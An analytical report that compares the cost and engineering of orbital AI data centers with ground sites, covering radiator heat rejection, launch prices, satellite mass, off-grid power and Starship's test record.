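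For orbits below 600 km, radiation is a weaker objection than repair or bandwidth. However, only small numbers of chips have undergone radiation tests, and a fleet would contain millions. A severe solar storm, expected once every 150 to 500 years, would also hit the whole fleet at once. It could temporarily overwhelm error correction, degrade the solar panels and increase the drag on every satellite.

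### Off-grid sites on the ground

The builders' main complaint is that new data centers wait too long for a grid connection, up to five years in many parts of the United States. But a developer on the ground can avoid the grid by generating power on site. In the best-known example, Musk's own company xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 122 days and reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas-fired generation there.

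An off-grid site can also run mostly on sunlight. Forethought priced two versions that would supply one kilowatt around the clock, one with only solar panels and batteries and another with a gas turbine for backup.

| | Solar and batteries | Solar, batteries and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 4.6 kW | 3.5 kW |
| Batteries | 80 kWh | 12 kWh |
| Gas turbine | None | 1 kW, in use 10% of the time |
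| Cost | $20,307 | $5,590 |

Long spells of bad weather account for most of the difference. Without gas, the site needs enough batteries to get through several dark days, and those batteries make up 69% of its cost. A gas turbine that runs a tenth of the time replaces most of them. With gas backup, the whole data center would cost $36.8 billion per gigawatt over five years, slightly less than one on the grid. A company can therefore avoid the wait for a grid connection at no extra cost, using equipment that already exists.

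Builders of orbital data centers can reply that off-grid power works for a few sites on the ground but not for hundreds. Gas turbines have a backlog of several years, and a site without them needs far more batteries. Solar power for one gigawatt of computing covers roughly 50 to 100 square kilometers, so most towns would have no room for it. An off-grid site doesn't raise its neighbors' electricity bills, but it still needs a local permit. By mid-2025, according to one industry tracker, local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion in data center projects in the United States.

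Computing on the ground has an enormous head start. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) cites projections that companies will spend more than $5 trillion on ground-based data centers by the end of the decade. That money also pays for more factories and trained crews, which should relieve some of the shortages builders complain about.

Altman wants to use robots to build data centers faster. In October 2026 he told the podcaster John Collison that OpenAI would direct its robotics program at this work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. AI-controlled robots would run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and put up the buildings, a plan at least as untested as SpaceX's. Collison asked whether the real obstacle was permits and parts rather than labor. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which would end the shortage "over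 a long period of time", but he didn't explain how they would help get permits from county boards.

### Which workloads could leave first

In *When to compute in space* (2025), Thummala and Falco, two engineers at Cornell University, propose a formal way to decide where a spacecraft operator should run a task. They first rule out any location that is too slow, unreliable, inaccurate or expensive for the task, or where the law forbids it. They then score the remaining locations from 0 to 1 on measures such as energy use, cost and the availability of a link, and take a weighted average of each location's scores.

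In the first of two examples with invented numbers, software watches a spacecraft for intruders and must respond within 250 milliseconds. Computers on the ground are too slow. An orbital data center scores 0.745 and the spacecraft's own computer scores 0.742, which is practically a tie. The spacecraft's computer was slightly ahead before the penalty for missing data.

In the second example, on AI training, a data center on the ground scores 0.784 and one in orbit scores 0.675. The ground scores higher partly because it is more reliable and responds faster, even though Thummala and Falco assumed that training would be cheaper in orbit, at $10 per unit of work instead of $12. Their measures don't include the bandwidth between satellites, which would have widened the gap. They made up the inputs, so the scores aren't evidence about any real satellite, but they show that the cheapest location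 isn't always the best one.

Processing satellite data is the easiest computing work to move into space, and some of it has already moved, as with China's Three-Body satellites. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Johnston of Starcloud says that satellite operators and governments that gather huge amounts of data are customers that would especially benefit. But moving this work frees up little power or water on the ground.

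Inference for people on the ground could come next, starting with models that fit on one satellite. Chatbots and long tasks that an AI system does on its own suit orbit because they send little data and can tolerate a short delay or a retry. Generating video uses far more energy per request, so moving it would reduce energy demand on the ground more, but it would also use more of the limited link capacity to Earth.

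Security could change this order for some customers. Nobody can walk into a satellite and copy a valuable AI model, although hackers could still attack the ground stations. But a satellite is easy to find, and an enemy could destroy it or jam its signals. When Iran jammed Starlink in 2026, more than 80% of the data was lost. SpaceX later cut the loss to around 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service. Hospitals and power companies can't tolerate such an interruption, so they have good reason to keep their computing on the ground.

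Training the largest models would be the last work to move to space. A single satellite can train a small model, as Starcloud's did using Shakespeare's works, but training a frontier model needs thousands of satellites, connected by links that nobody has yet put in orbit. Some work may never move, because the law requires the data to stay in a particular country or the customer needs a technician within reach.

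## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

A satellite has no air or water around it to carry away the heat from its chips. Space is cold and a vacuum insulates, but these facts do not make cooling in orbit either free, as some enthusiasts claim, or impossible, as some doubters claim.

Heat travels by conduction, convection and radiation. Conduction moves it through solids, for example from a chip into the metal plate pressed against it. Convection carries it in a moving fluid, which is how fans and chilled water cool a data center on the ground. Both need matter, so in orbit they can only move heat from one part of the satellite to another. Every object also radiates heat as electromagnetic waves, mostly infrared at everyday temperatures, which can travel through a vacuum. A satellite could also let water evaporate into space, as spacesuits do, but cooling 175 kilowatts of chips, the average for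 SpaceX's design, would take about six tons of water a day. To keep its chips cool for years, the satellite therefore has to rely on radiation.

Away from the Sun and Earth, the sky is only about three degrees above absolute zero, so it sends almost no heat back to a satellite. But the satellite can still lose heat only as fast as its surface emits it. *Cooling in space* (2026), a Longest Path Search blog post that works through the physics, considers whether cooling rules out orbital data centers altogether and concludes that cooling them is quite possible. The harder problem is how large and heavy the radiators must be.

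### The heat balance of a panel

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

A is the area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature.

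Forethought applies the law to a flat panel that radiates from both faces and has a coat of white paint. The paint emits infrared 92% as well as a perfect surface but absorbs only 9% of the sunlight that hits it. It can do both because most sunlight has a much shorter wavelength than the infrared that a warm panel gives off. The heat that each square meter can get rid of is what it emits minus what it absorbs:

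P(net) = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT(Earth)⁴)

Here α is the 9% absorption and S is the strength of sunlight, 1,366 watts per square meter. F is the fraction of the panel's view that Earth fills, about a quarter. Earth reflects a fraction a, about 30%, of the sunlight that reaches it and glows in the infrared like an object at 253 kelvins, or −20°C. For a panel at 20°C, the balance per square meter is as follows.

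| | Watts per square meter |
|---|---|
| Emitted from both faces | 770 |
| Absorbed from direct sunlight | −123 |
| Absorbed from sunlight reflected by Earth | −9 |
| Absorbed from Earth's own infrared | −5 |
| Net heat rejected | 633 |

At 40°C the net figure rises to 866 watts. Dividing the heat load by these figures gives the panel area.

| Heat to reject | Panel at 20°C | Panel at 40°C |
|---|---|---|
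| 175 kilowatts (one SpaceX satellite, average) | 276 m² | 202 m² |
| 1 megawatt | 1,580 m² | 1,155 m² |
| 1 gigawatt | 1.6 km² | 1.2 km² |

A panel of 276 square meters is slightly larger than a tennis court. If the satellite had to run at its peak of 250 kilowatts for long, it would need 395 square meters. A gigawatt needs a huge total area, but spread over about 5,700 such satellites.

Forethought's formula underestimates the heat a panel absorbs from Earth because it applies the paint's 9% absorption to Earth's infrared as well as to sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the right figure for Earth's infrared is 92%. The panel then absorbs 53 watts per square meter from Earth instead of 5, the net heat it radiates falls to about 585 watts per square meter, and the 175-kilowatt satellite needs 299 square meters of panel instead of 276. But the formula also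 assumes that one face always points directly at the Sun. An operator could turn the panel edge-on to the Sun and avoid most of the 123 watts per square meter it absorbs from sunlight, which would more than make up for the error.

In most published designs with separate radiators, the radiators are less than half the size of the solar array, which every such satellite must also unfold. The array is larger because solar cells turn only a fifth to a third of sunlight into electricity, while a radiator can give off heat from both faces. A company that can't unfold radiators of this size therefore can't unfold the array needed to power the chips.

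### How hot a radiator can run

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a modestly hotter radiator can be much smaller. At 80°C, a panel in Forethought's model rejects 1,485 watts per square meter, and the 175-kilowatt satellite would need only 118 square meters of radiator. At 150°C, the panel rejects 3,208 watts per square meter.

The chips' temperature limit rules out most of this gain. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator must be cooler than the chips, and some of the temperature difference is lost inside the chip's package, at the cold plate, in the coolant loop and across the panel. Modern AI chips slow down at around 85°C, according to Forethought, and liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. That limits the coolant to between 40 and 60°C.

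Hot chips also waste energy, because their transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) estimated that Nvidia's Rubin processor uses 0.213 joules per token with coolant at 45°C. At 60°C it uses 0.274 joules, 29% more, and runs at a lower clock speed. The hotter radiator is about a sixth smaller for the same power, but because the chip needs more power for the same work, the radiator area per token grows by about 7%. These percentages are uncertain because they were extrapolated from a single published operating point. Still, the best temperature for the whole satellite may be well below the highest one the chips can survive.

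A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could avoid the limit by moving heat from cool chips to a hot radiator. But it would need electricity from additional solar panels, and that electricity would also become heat that the radiator must reject. Forethought judged that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

### Radiator mass and the cost of cooling

The cost of a radiator in orbit depends mainly on its mass, so engineers compare designs by the watts of heat rejected per kilogram. The radiators on the International Space Station reject about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought. They date from the 1990s, and they run cold because they serve a crew. Their ammonia coolant leaves the panels at about −40°C.

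Forethought estimates 175 watts per kilogram for a carbon-fiber panel at 20°C. The panel would weigh 2.4 kilograms per square meter, and pumps and pipes would add half as much again. Its more optimistic design, a thinner honeycomb panel at 40°C, would reach 360 watts per kilogram, with more of the improvement coming from the thinner panel than from the higher temperature. Nobody has flown such panels at close to the size a data center needs. The best hardware evidence comes from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which built carbon-composite radiators and tested them on the ground. Forethought infers from those tests that a complete system would reject about 90 watts per kilogram.

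| Radiator | Temperature | Watts per kilogram | Tons per gigawatt | Launch cost at $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | Coolant leaves at −40°C | 13 | 77,000 | $7.7 billion |
| Space Station design, run warm | About 20°C | About 30 | 33,000 | $3.3 billion |
| NASA ground prototype | Moderately warm | About 90 | 11,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Forethought, conservative | 20°C | 175 | 5,700 | $0.6 billion |
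| Forethought, hopeful | 40°C | 360 | 2,800 | $0.3 billion |

Forethought finds that, with its own panels, radiators make up only 2% to 4.5% of an orbital data center's total cost. Operators on the ground spend more on cooling, roughly $3 billion per gigawatt, and even Google and Meta use 7% to 10% of their electricity there to remove heat.

In Forethought's middle scenario, computing in space would cost more than on the grid if radiators don't improve on the 1990s design. Forethought calculates that the old design would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, raising the total from $35.0 billion to $38.5 billion, compared with $37.6 billion for a site on the grid. This calculation corresponds to about 30 watts per kilogram rather than 13, so it already assumes that the old panels run at roughly 20°C. At 13 watts per kilogram, with the coolant as cold as on the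 Space Station, the total would exceed $42 billion.

Old panels in a warm loop would probably perform somewhere between those two figures. A panel emits 2.5 times as much heat at 20°C as at −40°C, but the old panels are already warmer than −40°C on average, because the ammonia enters warmer and cools to that temperature only by the time it leaves. The increase would therefore be smaller. Launch prices matter even more than panel temperature. At $50 per kilogram, even the worst radiators in the table would add less than $4 billion to a total of $30.3 billion, and orbit would remain cheaper than the ground.

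NASA's prototype is a better guide than the Space Station to what a company would build today. At 90 watts per kilogram, the middle scenario's cost rises to about $36 billion, including the 38% added for equipment left idle when chips fail. This is slightly less than the $36.8 billion for an off-grid site with solar panels and gas turbines. Counting only the extra launch cost, the two would break even at a little over 60 watts per kilogram. Heavier panels would also cost more to build, so the actual break-even point is somewhat higher.

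### Pumped loops, combined panels and tethers

Most proposals keep the solar array, the computers and the radiator separate, as on existing satellites. Pumps circulate liquid through pipes to carry heat from the chips to the radiator. This lets designers pack the chips close together for fast communication, and the radiator can be small because it runs warm and radiates from both faces. But a large satellite has to move megawatts of heat over long distances, and the pumps, joints and pipes have to work for years without repair.

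The combined panel that Gaalema and colleagues propose eliminates the long pipes. Each panel is about 1.7 meters square and less than a centimeter thick, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and one kilowatt of computing in between. The back is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box that holds a little water at low pressure. The water evaporates near the hot chips and condenses on the cooler parts of the box, and a wick draws it back. This spreads the heat over about a meter without a pump. The radiator, which radiates only from its back face, runs at about 35°C, and the chips stay near 41°C because the heat has only a short way to travel.

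They compared their panel with three designs that have separate radiators. The areas below are relative to each design's solar array.

| Design | Radiator temperature | Chip temperature | Radiator area | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined panel | 35°C | 41°C | 100% | 0.204 J |
| Separate, liquid-cooled | 45°C | 90°C | 41% | 0.213 J |
| Separate, liquid-cooled | 60°C | 105°C | 34% | 0.274 J |
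| Separate, with speculative high-performance cooling | 80°C | 105°C | 27% | 0.274 J |

The combined panel needs more than twice as much radiator area as the 45°C design, but its radiator also serves as the frame that holds up the solar cells. The radiator accounts for 2.4 of the panel's 3.15 kilograms per square meter, and the solar cells for about half a kilogram. A 150-ton satellite would carry about 16,000 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, and would have roughly 16 megawatts for computing. That is about 112 kilowatts per ton, slightly better than the 100 Musk assumes.

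The design exists only on paper and depends on custom chips, custom solar cells and a vapor chamber that nobody has built at this size and weight. Gaalema and colleagues rank twisting of the long, flexible strip as their most serious structural risk, but they haven't yet analyzed it. They shield the top of the chips with only three millimeters of plastic, which they admit may be marginal, and they plan to fly at 1,000 km, where radiation is much stronger than at 600 km. Cooling would work almost as well at the lower orbit, because Earth's infrared would warm the ideal radiator by less than two degrees.

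Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, also divide the satellite into small units but keep a pumped loop in each. Thousands of two-kilowatt nodes would hang along a cable several kilometers long, which gravity would keep taut and upright. In each node, water would carry heat from the chips to a two-by-three-meter radiator, keeping the electronics at about 80°C. The radiator would weigh 5 kilograms, so it would reject 400 watts per kilogram, more than Forethought's best panel. Its area is generous for two kilowatts, but its assumed weight of about 0.8 kilograms per square meter is optimistic, at a third of what Forethought allows for its lightest system.

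### Punctures and weight

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) makes the most detailed engineering objection. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, accepts that orbital data centers are technically feasible but argues that a working radiator is much heavier than a bare panel, because it has to survive for years in orbit and because the rest of the satellite obstructs it.

In his main example, one megawatt of computing produces 1.25 megawatts of heat, because pumps, power converters and communications also use electricity. A radiator at 350 kelvins, or 77°C, emits 651 watts per square meter but absorbs 150 from the Sun, Earth and other parts of the satellite, so it removes a net 501 watts per square meter. The satellite needs 2,500 square meters of radiator. At 5 kilograms per square meter, the radiator weighs 12.5 tons, or 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Musk's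 figure for the whole satellite, including solar panels and chips, is 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

Some of that weight protects against punctures. Tiny meteoroids and bits of debris hit every satellite, and one hole can drain a coolant loop. The chance of escaping all punctures falls exponentially with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If a radiator of 276 square meters has a 10% chance of a puncture during its working life, one of 1,580 square meters, enough for a megawatt, has a 45% chance. Engineers can divide a large radiator into sections and add valves that close off a leaking one, but the valves, sensors and duplicate pipes all add mass. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter for complete radiators, and Forethought's estimates of 2.4 and 3.6 are near the bottom of that range.

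His example assumes an optimistic radiator temperature. As he points out, 77°C leaves almost no room for the temperature drops between the radiator and the chips. At the 40°C that Forethought uses, the same formula gives a radiator of about 4,700 square meters and 23 tons, or 43 watts of computing per kilogram of radiator, which is below the break-even point of a little over 60.

But Turyshev's formula assumes that each square meter of panel radiates from only one face, whereas Forethought's panel radiates from both. If both faces had an equally clear view of space and the panel still weighed 5 kilograms per square meter, the weight of his radiator would fall from 23 tons to about 12, and it would support about 85 watts per kilogram. So the disagreement is mostly about whether both faces can radiate freely and how much weight puncture protection adds.

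A clear view for both faces of a radiator is hard to guarantee. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that solar arrays and antennas can block the view, and that the best angle for cooling may conflict with the best one for power or communication. It therefore recommends that operators schedule work by how much heat the satellite can shed over the coming orbit, as well as by its current temperature.

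Small units make punctures less serious. A fleet of 175-kilowatt satellites would be hit as often per square meter as one giant station, but each leak would disable at most one satellite. In the combined-panel design, a leak would empty one sealed chamber out of about 16,000, so the panels wouldn't need a network of valves.

### Evidence from flight

Thousands of satellites already cool themselves by radiation, but they produce far less heat than an orbital data center would. Van Berkel looked at Starlink's V2 mini satellites, whose solar panels he assumes produce about 40 kilowatts. Musk has said that AI processors can operate at 370 kelvins (97°C). At that temperature, a perfect radiator would need 19 square meters of two-sided panel to shed 40 kilowatts. In pictures, the satellites' radiators look two to three times smaller than that. Van Berkel suggests this may be because the solar panels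 produce less power than he assumed, some of the power charges batteries during the day, or fins add surface area. He thinks satellites could probably handle 100 kilowatts without pumps by conducting heat straight from the chips to the radiator.

This is weak evidence. Nobody measured the radiators' temperature or the heat they shed, and a communications satellite also sends some of its power away as radio waves. His calculation ignores the heat the radiator absorbs. With a radiator at 40°C instead of 97°C, the same satellite would need about 37 square meters of radiator area.

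Cooling for AI chips in orbit has so far been tested only at a small scale. Starcloud-1 carried a single chip, so its flight reveals little about how to cool hundreds. *Space-CIM* (2026), which proposes chips that compute inside their memory and so produce less heat, counts that flight as a milestone but still lists cooling among the major obstacles to large-scale use.

Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy would be much harder to cool. Nvidia aims to make it only a third as heavy as the equivalent rack on the ground, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). But a lighter box needs just as large a radiator. If its 72 processors drew 1,800 watts each, the figure Gaalema and colleagues use for Rubin on the ground, they would produce about 130 kilowatts of heat. Shedding that heat at 40°C would take a panel of about 150 square meters.

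To settle the matter, a company would have to run at least 100 kilowatts of AI chips in orbit at full load for a year or more. It would also have to publish the temperatures of the chips, coolant and radiator, and the mass of the whole cooling system, including pumps, valves and puncture protection. A year would cover the seasons when a dawn-dusk satellite passes through Earth's shadow, and would begin to show how often the system leaks and how fast the white paint darkens. In Forethought's formula, doubling the sunlight the paint absorbs cuts the heat a 20°C panel rejects from 633 to about 496 watts per square meter.

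TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres* reports that a start-up called Orbital plans to launch a satellite in April 2027 to test whether Nvidia processors can run continuously in orbit. SpaceX's first full-size satellite would be large enough for the complete test. If its cooling system rejected at least 90 watts per kilogram with coolant no hotter than 60°C, cooling would no longer be a serious objection at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. If it rejected only 30 watts per kilogram, orbital computing would need cheaper launches to compete with computing on the ground.

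## Launch prices and the cost of a gigawatt in orbit

Every panel, chip and radiator in an orbital data center has to go up on a rocket, so the launch price affects almost every cost in orbit. Analysts disagree even about today's price. Turyshev uses about $3,360 per kilogram, based on SpaceX's published terms of $74 million for up to 22 tons on its Falcon 9 rocket. Forethought and *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), both use about $1,500. Bain & Company, another consultancy, uses about $600, or $14 million for a flight carrying 23 tons, which looks more like SpaceX's own cost than a price it would offer a customer. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, but most of its rivals in orbital computing would have to pay whatever it charges.

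### Two break-even prices

Forethought calculates that solar power alone would break even at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, while a whole data center would need a lower price. Enough Starlink-like panels to supply one kilowatt around the clock for five years cost about $1,200 and weigh 17.6 kilograms. Launching them at $250 per kilogram adds $4,400. The total of roughly $5,600 matches the cost of an off-grid system on the ground with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine. A lighter array that Forethought designed on paper would break even at about $570 per kilogram.

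This comparison favors orbit because it counts the full cost of the ground equipment against only five years of power. Forethought's model of whole data centers spreads such costs over 20 years. On that basis, five years of off-grid power would cost about $1,400, excluding interest and replacement batteries. Starlink-style panels could match that only if launches were almost free.

The second break-even price, about $100 per kilogram, is therefore the better guide. It comes from six cases, each covering one gigawatt of computing over five years and including $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

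| Case | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Launch price explains only part of the difference between the orbital cases, because the cheaper ones also assume lighter equipment. Its effect alone can be calculated from the satellite's mass. In the $100 case, radiators weigh about 2.8 kilograms per kilowatt and make up 8% of the satellite's mass, so the whole satellite weighs about 35 kilograms per kilowatt. With the 38% that Forethought adds for chip failures, each extra dollar per kilogram raises the cost of a gigawatt by about $48 million. The same satellite would cost the following at other launch prices.

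| Launch price per kg | Cost per gigawatt | Compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $102 billion | 2.7 times |
| $600 | $59 billion | 1.6 times |
| $250 | $42 billion | 1.1 times |
| $155 | $37.6 billion | Equal |
| $100 | $35.0 billion | 0.9 times |
| $50 | $32.6 billion | 0.9 times |

Cutting the launch price from $1,500 to $155 per kilogram would by itself reduce the cost of a gigawatt of computing in orbit from nearly three times the cost on the ground to about the same. Cuts below $100 per kilogram matter much less, because most of the remaining cost is chips.

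### How often a Starship must fly

Falcon 9 can't reach these prices, because SpaceX throws away its upper stage on every flight. SpaceX wants to reuse both parts of Starship, the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage, Ship. Forethought assumes the pair costs $90 million to build and, in the cases below, another $4 million to $5 million per flight.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
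|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |

Reusing a launch vehicle saves the most over its first few flights. With five flights per vehicle, launch would cost about $153 per kilogram, roughly the price at which orbit breaks even with the grid. Going from 10 flights to 25 would save only $42 per kilogram. Propellant and ground operations would still cost about $13 per kilogram, however often the vehicle flies.

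SpaceX has reused one Falcon booster 33 times, and about 15 reuses is typical. Falcon boosters never reach orbit, but the Ship returns at orbital speed, and the air heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem for Starship. NASA reused its Space Shuttles for 30 years, but the work between flights kept them expensive. If repairs and operations cost $20 million per flight instead of $5 million, launching on a Starship that flew ten times would cost $193 per kilogram, too much for the satellite in the $100 case.

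These figures are SpaceX's costs, excluding profit, and assume a full load to an orbit that is easy to reach. A dawn-dusk orbit runs slightly against Earth's rotation, so the rocket gets no boost from that rotation and can carry less.

### Musk's ten kilograms per kilowatt

Musk's plan for 100 GW of new computing a year assumes satellites that weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt. In Forethought's most optimistic design, the solar panels weigh 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt and the radiators 2.8, for a total of about 11 before counting the chips.

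Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's computer for orbit, weighs about 500 kilograms, company vice president Ian Buck told journalists, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy* (2026). If it draws between 130 and 175 kilowatts, it adds 3 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt, bringing the total to 14 or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. That total excludes the frame, thrusters, lasers and shielding.

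Musk may be counting the power a satellite produces when it is new. Forethought's panels are about 50% oversized at launch to allow for degradation, so when new they weigh only 5.6 kilograms per kilowatt. Even by that measure, the panels, radiators and computer together weigh 11 or 12 kilograms per kilowatt. The combined panel proposed by Gaalema and colleagues would weigh about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, but it is only a design.

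Other analysts assume much heavier satellites. Turyshev estimates 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt for panels, 12.5 for radiators, and 5 to 30 for everything else. Elbert and colleagues estimate that launching one gigawatt would cost about $30 billion at today's price, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Bain & Company estimates roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches per gigawatt, which implies 23 kilograms per kilowatt.

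In Forethought's slower launch scenario, 1,095 Starships carry about 4 GW into orbit. At 150 tons per Starship, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, close to the 35 calculated from Forethought's radiators.

| Estimate | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch bill per gigawatt at $1,500 per kg | At $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 | $15 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Elbert and colleagues | 20 | $30 billion | $2.0 billion |
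| Bain & Company | 23 | $35 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Forethought's launch scenario | 41 | $62 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Turyshev | 34 to 59 | $51 to $89 billion | $3.4 to $5.9 billion |

At $100 per kilogram, the difference between Musk's mass estimate and Forethought's changes the launch cost by about $3 billion per gigawatt, which is large but wouldn't by itself determine whether computing is cheaper in orbit or on the ground. The difference matters much more for how fast a fleet can grow. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a million tons a year would put 24 GW of computing in orbit instead of 100. To launch 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need about 41,000 flights at 100 tons each, or more than 110 a day.

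### Why the forecasts disagree

Bain & Company estimates that 100 megawatts of orbital computing would cost about 50% more per kilowatt today than a similar site on the ground. That is close to what Forethought's middle satellite would cost at Bain's launch price of $600 per kilogram. Like Forethought, Bain assumes that chips cost about the same in orbit and on the ground. It expects launch costs per unit of computing to fall by as much as 80% by 2035, so that orbital data centers begin to scale in the early 2030s and the economics start to favor them by the mid-2030s. For that to happen, Bain thinks launch prices must fall to about $50 to $100 per kilogram and a rack of processors must weigh about half as much as it does now. Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy already weighs a third as much as the ground version.

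Elbert and colleagues are more pessimistic. They estimate that a megawatt of computing costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, making orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. If launch prices fell by two thirds and satellites weighed half as much, orbit would still cost 1.5 times as much with a satellite failure rate of 10%, and 1.8 times as much with a rate of 30%. In their most aggressive case, with a fully developed Starship and larger satellites, orbit costs 1.2 times as much, or 1.1 times with a failure rate of 5%.

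BCG's present-day ratio is close to the 2.7 for Forethought's satellite at $1,500 per kilogram, but it has a different cause. In the BCG analysis, launches make up only about a fifth of the cost of an orbital data center. Even with free launches, orbit would still cost about twice as much as the ground. Chips make up about half of the orbital cost, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than an entire ground data center costs over the same 20 years. BCG must therefore assume that an operator in orbit buys far more chips or pays far more for each. Failures probably explain much of this, since Elbert and colleagues point out that a single failure may force the operator to retire a whole satellite.

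Cutting launch prices by two-thirds would bring them to about $500 per kilogram, and halving the weight of satellites would bring it to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought estimates that with both changes, a gigawatt in orbit would cost about $37 billion, about the same as a gigawatt on the grid. Elbert and colleagues still find it at least 50% more expensive. Neither estimate uses failure rates from a large fleet of AI satellites, because no such fleet exists.

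Elbert and colleagues nevertheless expect orbital data centers to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year. They think some customers will pay extra, such as governments that want to keep sensitive data off foreign networks. They also expect demand from inference that can wait, such as producing documents or video in batches. But customers who can accept a delay have little reason to pay 50% more for computing in orbit unless no more power is available on the ground.

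Some of these forecasters have money at stake. SpaceX sells launches and would also sell computing in orbit. Nvidia sells chips for use on Earth and in orbit. BCG and Bain sell advice to companies and investors, who are more likely to buy it if the subject seems important. Forethought is a research group and Turyshev works at a NASA laboratory, so neither has an obvious product to promote. The most pessimistic statement comes from SpaceX, in the risk warnings of its prospectus.

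SpaceX may also build orbital data centers at a loss. Forethought thinks the company will be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years and could use that time to lock in the market before rivals catch up. A large first fleet would therefore not prove that computing in orbit had become cheaper.

### Build costs and links to the ground

Turyshev reduces the question to an inequality. An orbital data center can compete only if

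(L + B) × m + C(link) + C(ops) ≤ C(ground)

L is the launch price and B is the cost of building the satellite, both in dollars per kilogram, and m is the mass per kilowatt. The other terms are the costs of links to the ground, operations, and equivalent infrastructure on Earth, all in dollars per kilowatt. Both sides exclude the cost of chips.

If infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, an orbital system weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match it by spending $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on launch and construction together. Falcon 9's published launch price is 3.4 to 13.5 times that allowance, and it doesn't include building the satellite. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links or operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kilogram.

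Forethought expects satellites to be cheap to build. Its middle case costs $9.4 billion per gigawatt without chips, or $6.8 billion before the surcharge for failures. Launch accounts for $3.5 billion of the lower figure. The remaining $3.3 billion pays for the panels, radiators and structure, which works out to a little under $100 per kilogram of satellite. By comparison, a new car sells for roughly $20 to $30 per kilogram. Mass production might bring satellites down to Forethought's figure, since they consist mostly of panels. But another $55 per kilogram in construction costs would eliminate the saving over the grid, as would a launch price of $155 per kilogram.

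Forethought's list of orbital costs also omits links to the ground. Turyshev assumes a laser ground station costs between $5 million and $50 million, and an operator needs several because clouds block the beam. In one of his examples, the ground network costs $10,000 per kilowatt, which would use up the whole allowance at the low end of his range.

An operator's communications costs depend on how much data its work moves. In Turyshev's example, a one-megawatt satellite has a 200-gigabit-per-second laser, but a ground station is in view only a fifth of the time, and clouds sometimes block the link. The average rate is about 26 gigabits per second, enough for 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. Generating text requires far less. At 0.213 joules per token, Gaalema and colleagues' figure for Nvidia's Rubin processor, a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or about 70 megabytes.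 Even at ten cents a gigabyte, sending that text down would cost only about $50 a year per kilowatt. Sending prompts and documents up would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the result.

So links are a serious cost for jobs that exchange large files with Earth, and a minor one for chatbots. But a chatbot needs constant contact, which a satellite with one laser and a few ground stations can't provide. Turyshev therefore favors computers that share a communications network, because the network's budget already covers pointing, ground stations and links between satellites. SpaceX has such a network in Starlink, which gives it an advantage over Starcloud.

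### Starship's record to December 2026

Starship has made 15 test flights since 2023, four of them in 2026, and has reached orbit twice. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reports that on the 13th flight, on 24 July, the booster came down on target off Texas but hit the water hard. The 14th flight, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit, and its upper stage splashed down in the Pacific about three hours after launch.

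The 15th flight left Texas on 13 November and released 26 Starlink satellites, as many as the previous flight. After 14 orbits and about 22.5 hours, the Ship returned to the launch site, where the tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX says the heat shield worked properly, according to Mediafax's *Imagini incredibile. O navă uriașă a revenit pe Pământ* (2026).

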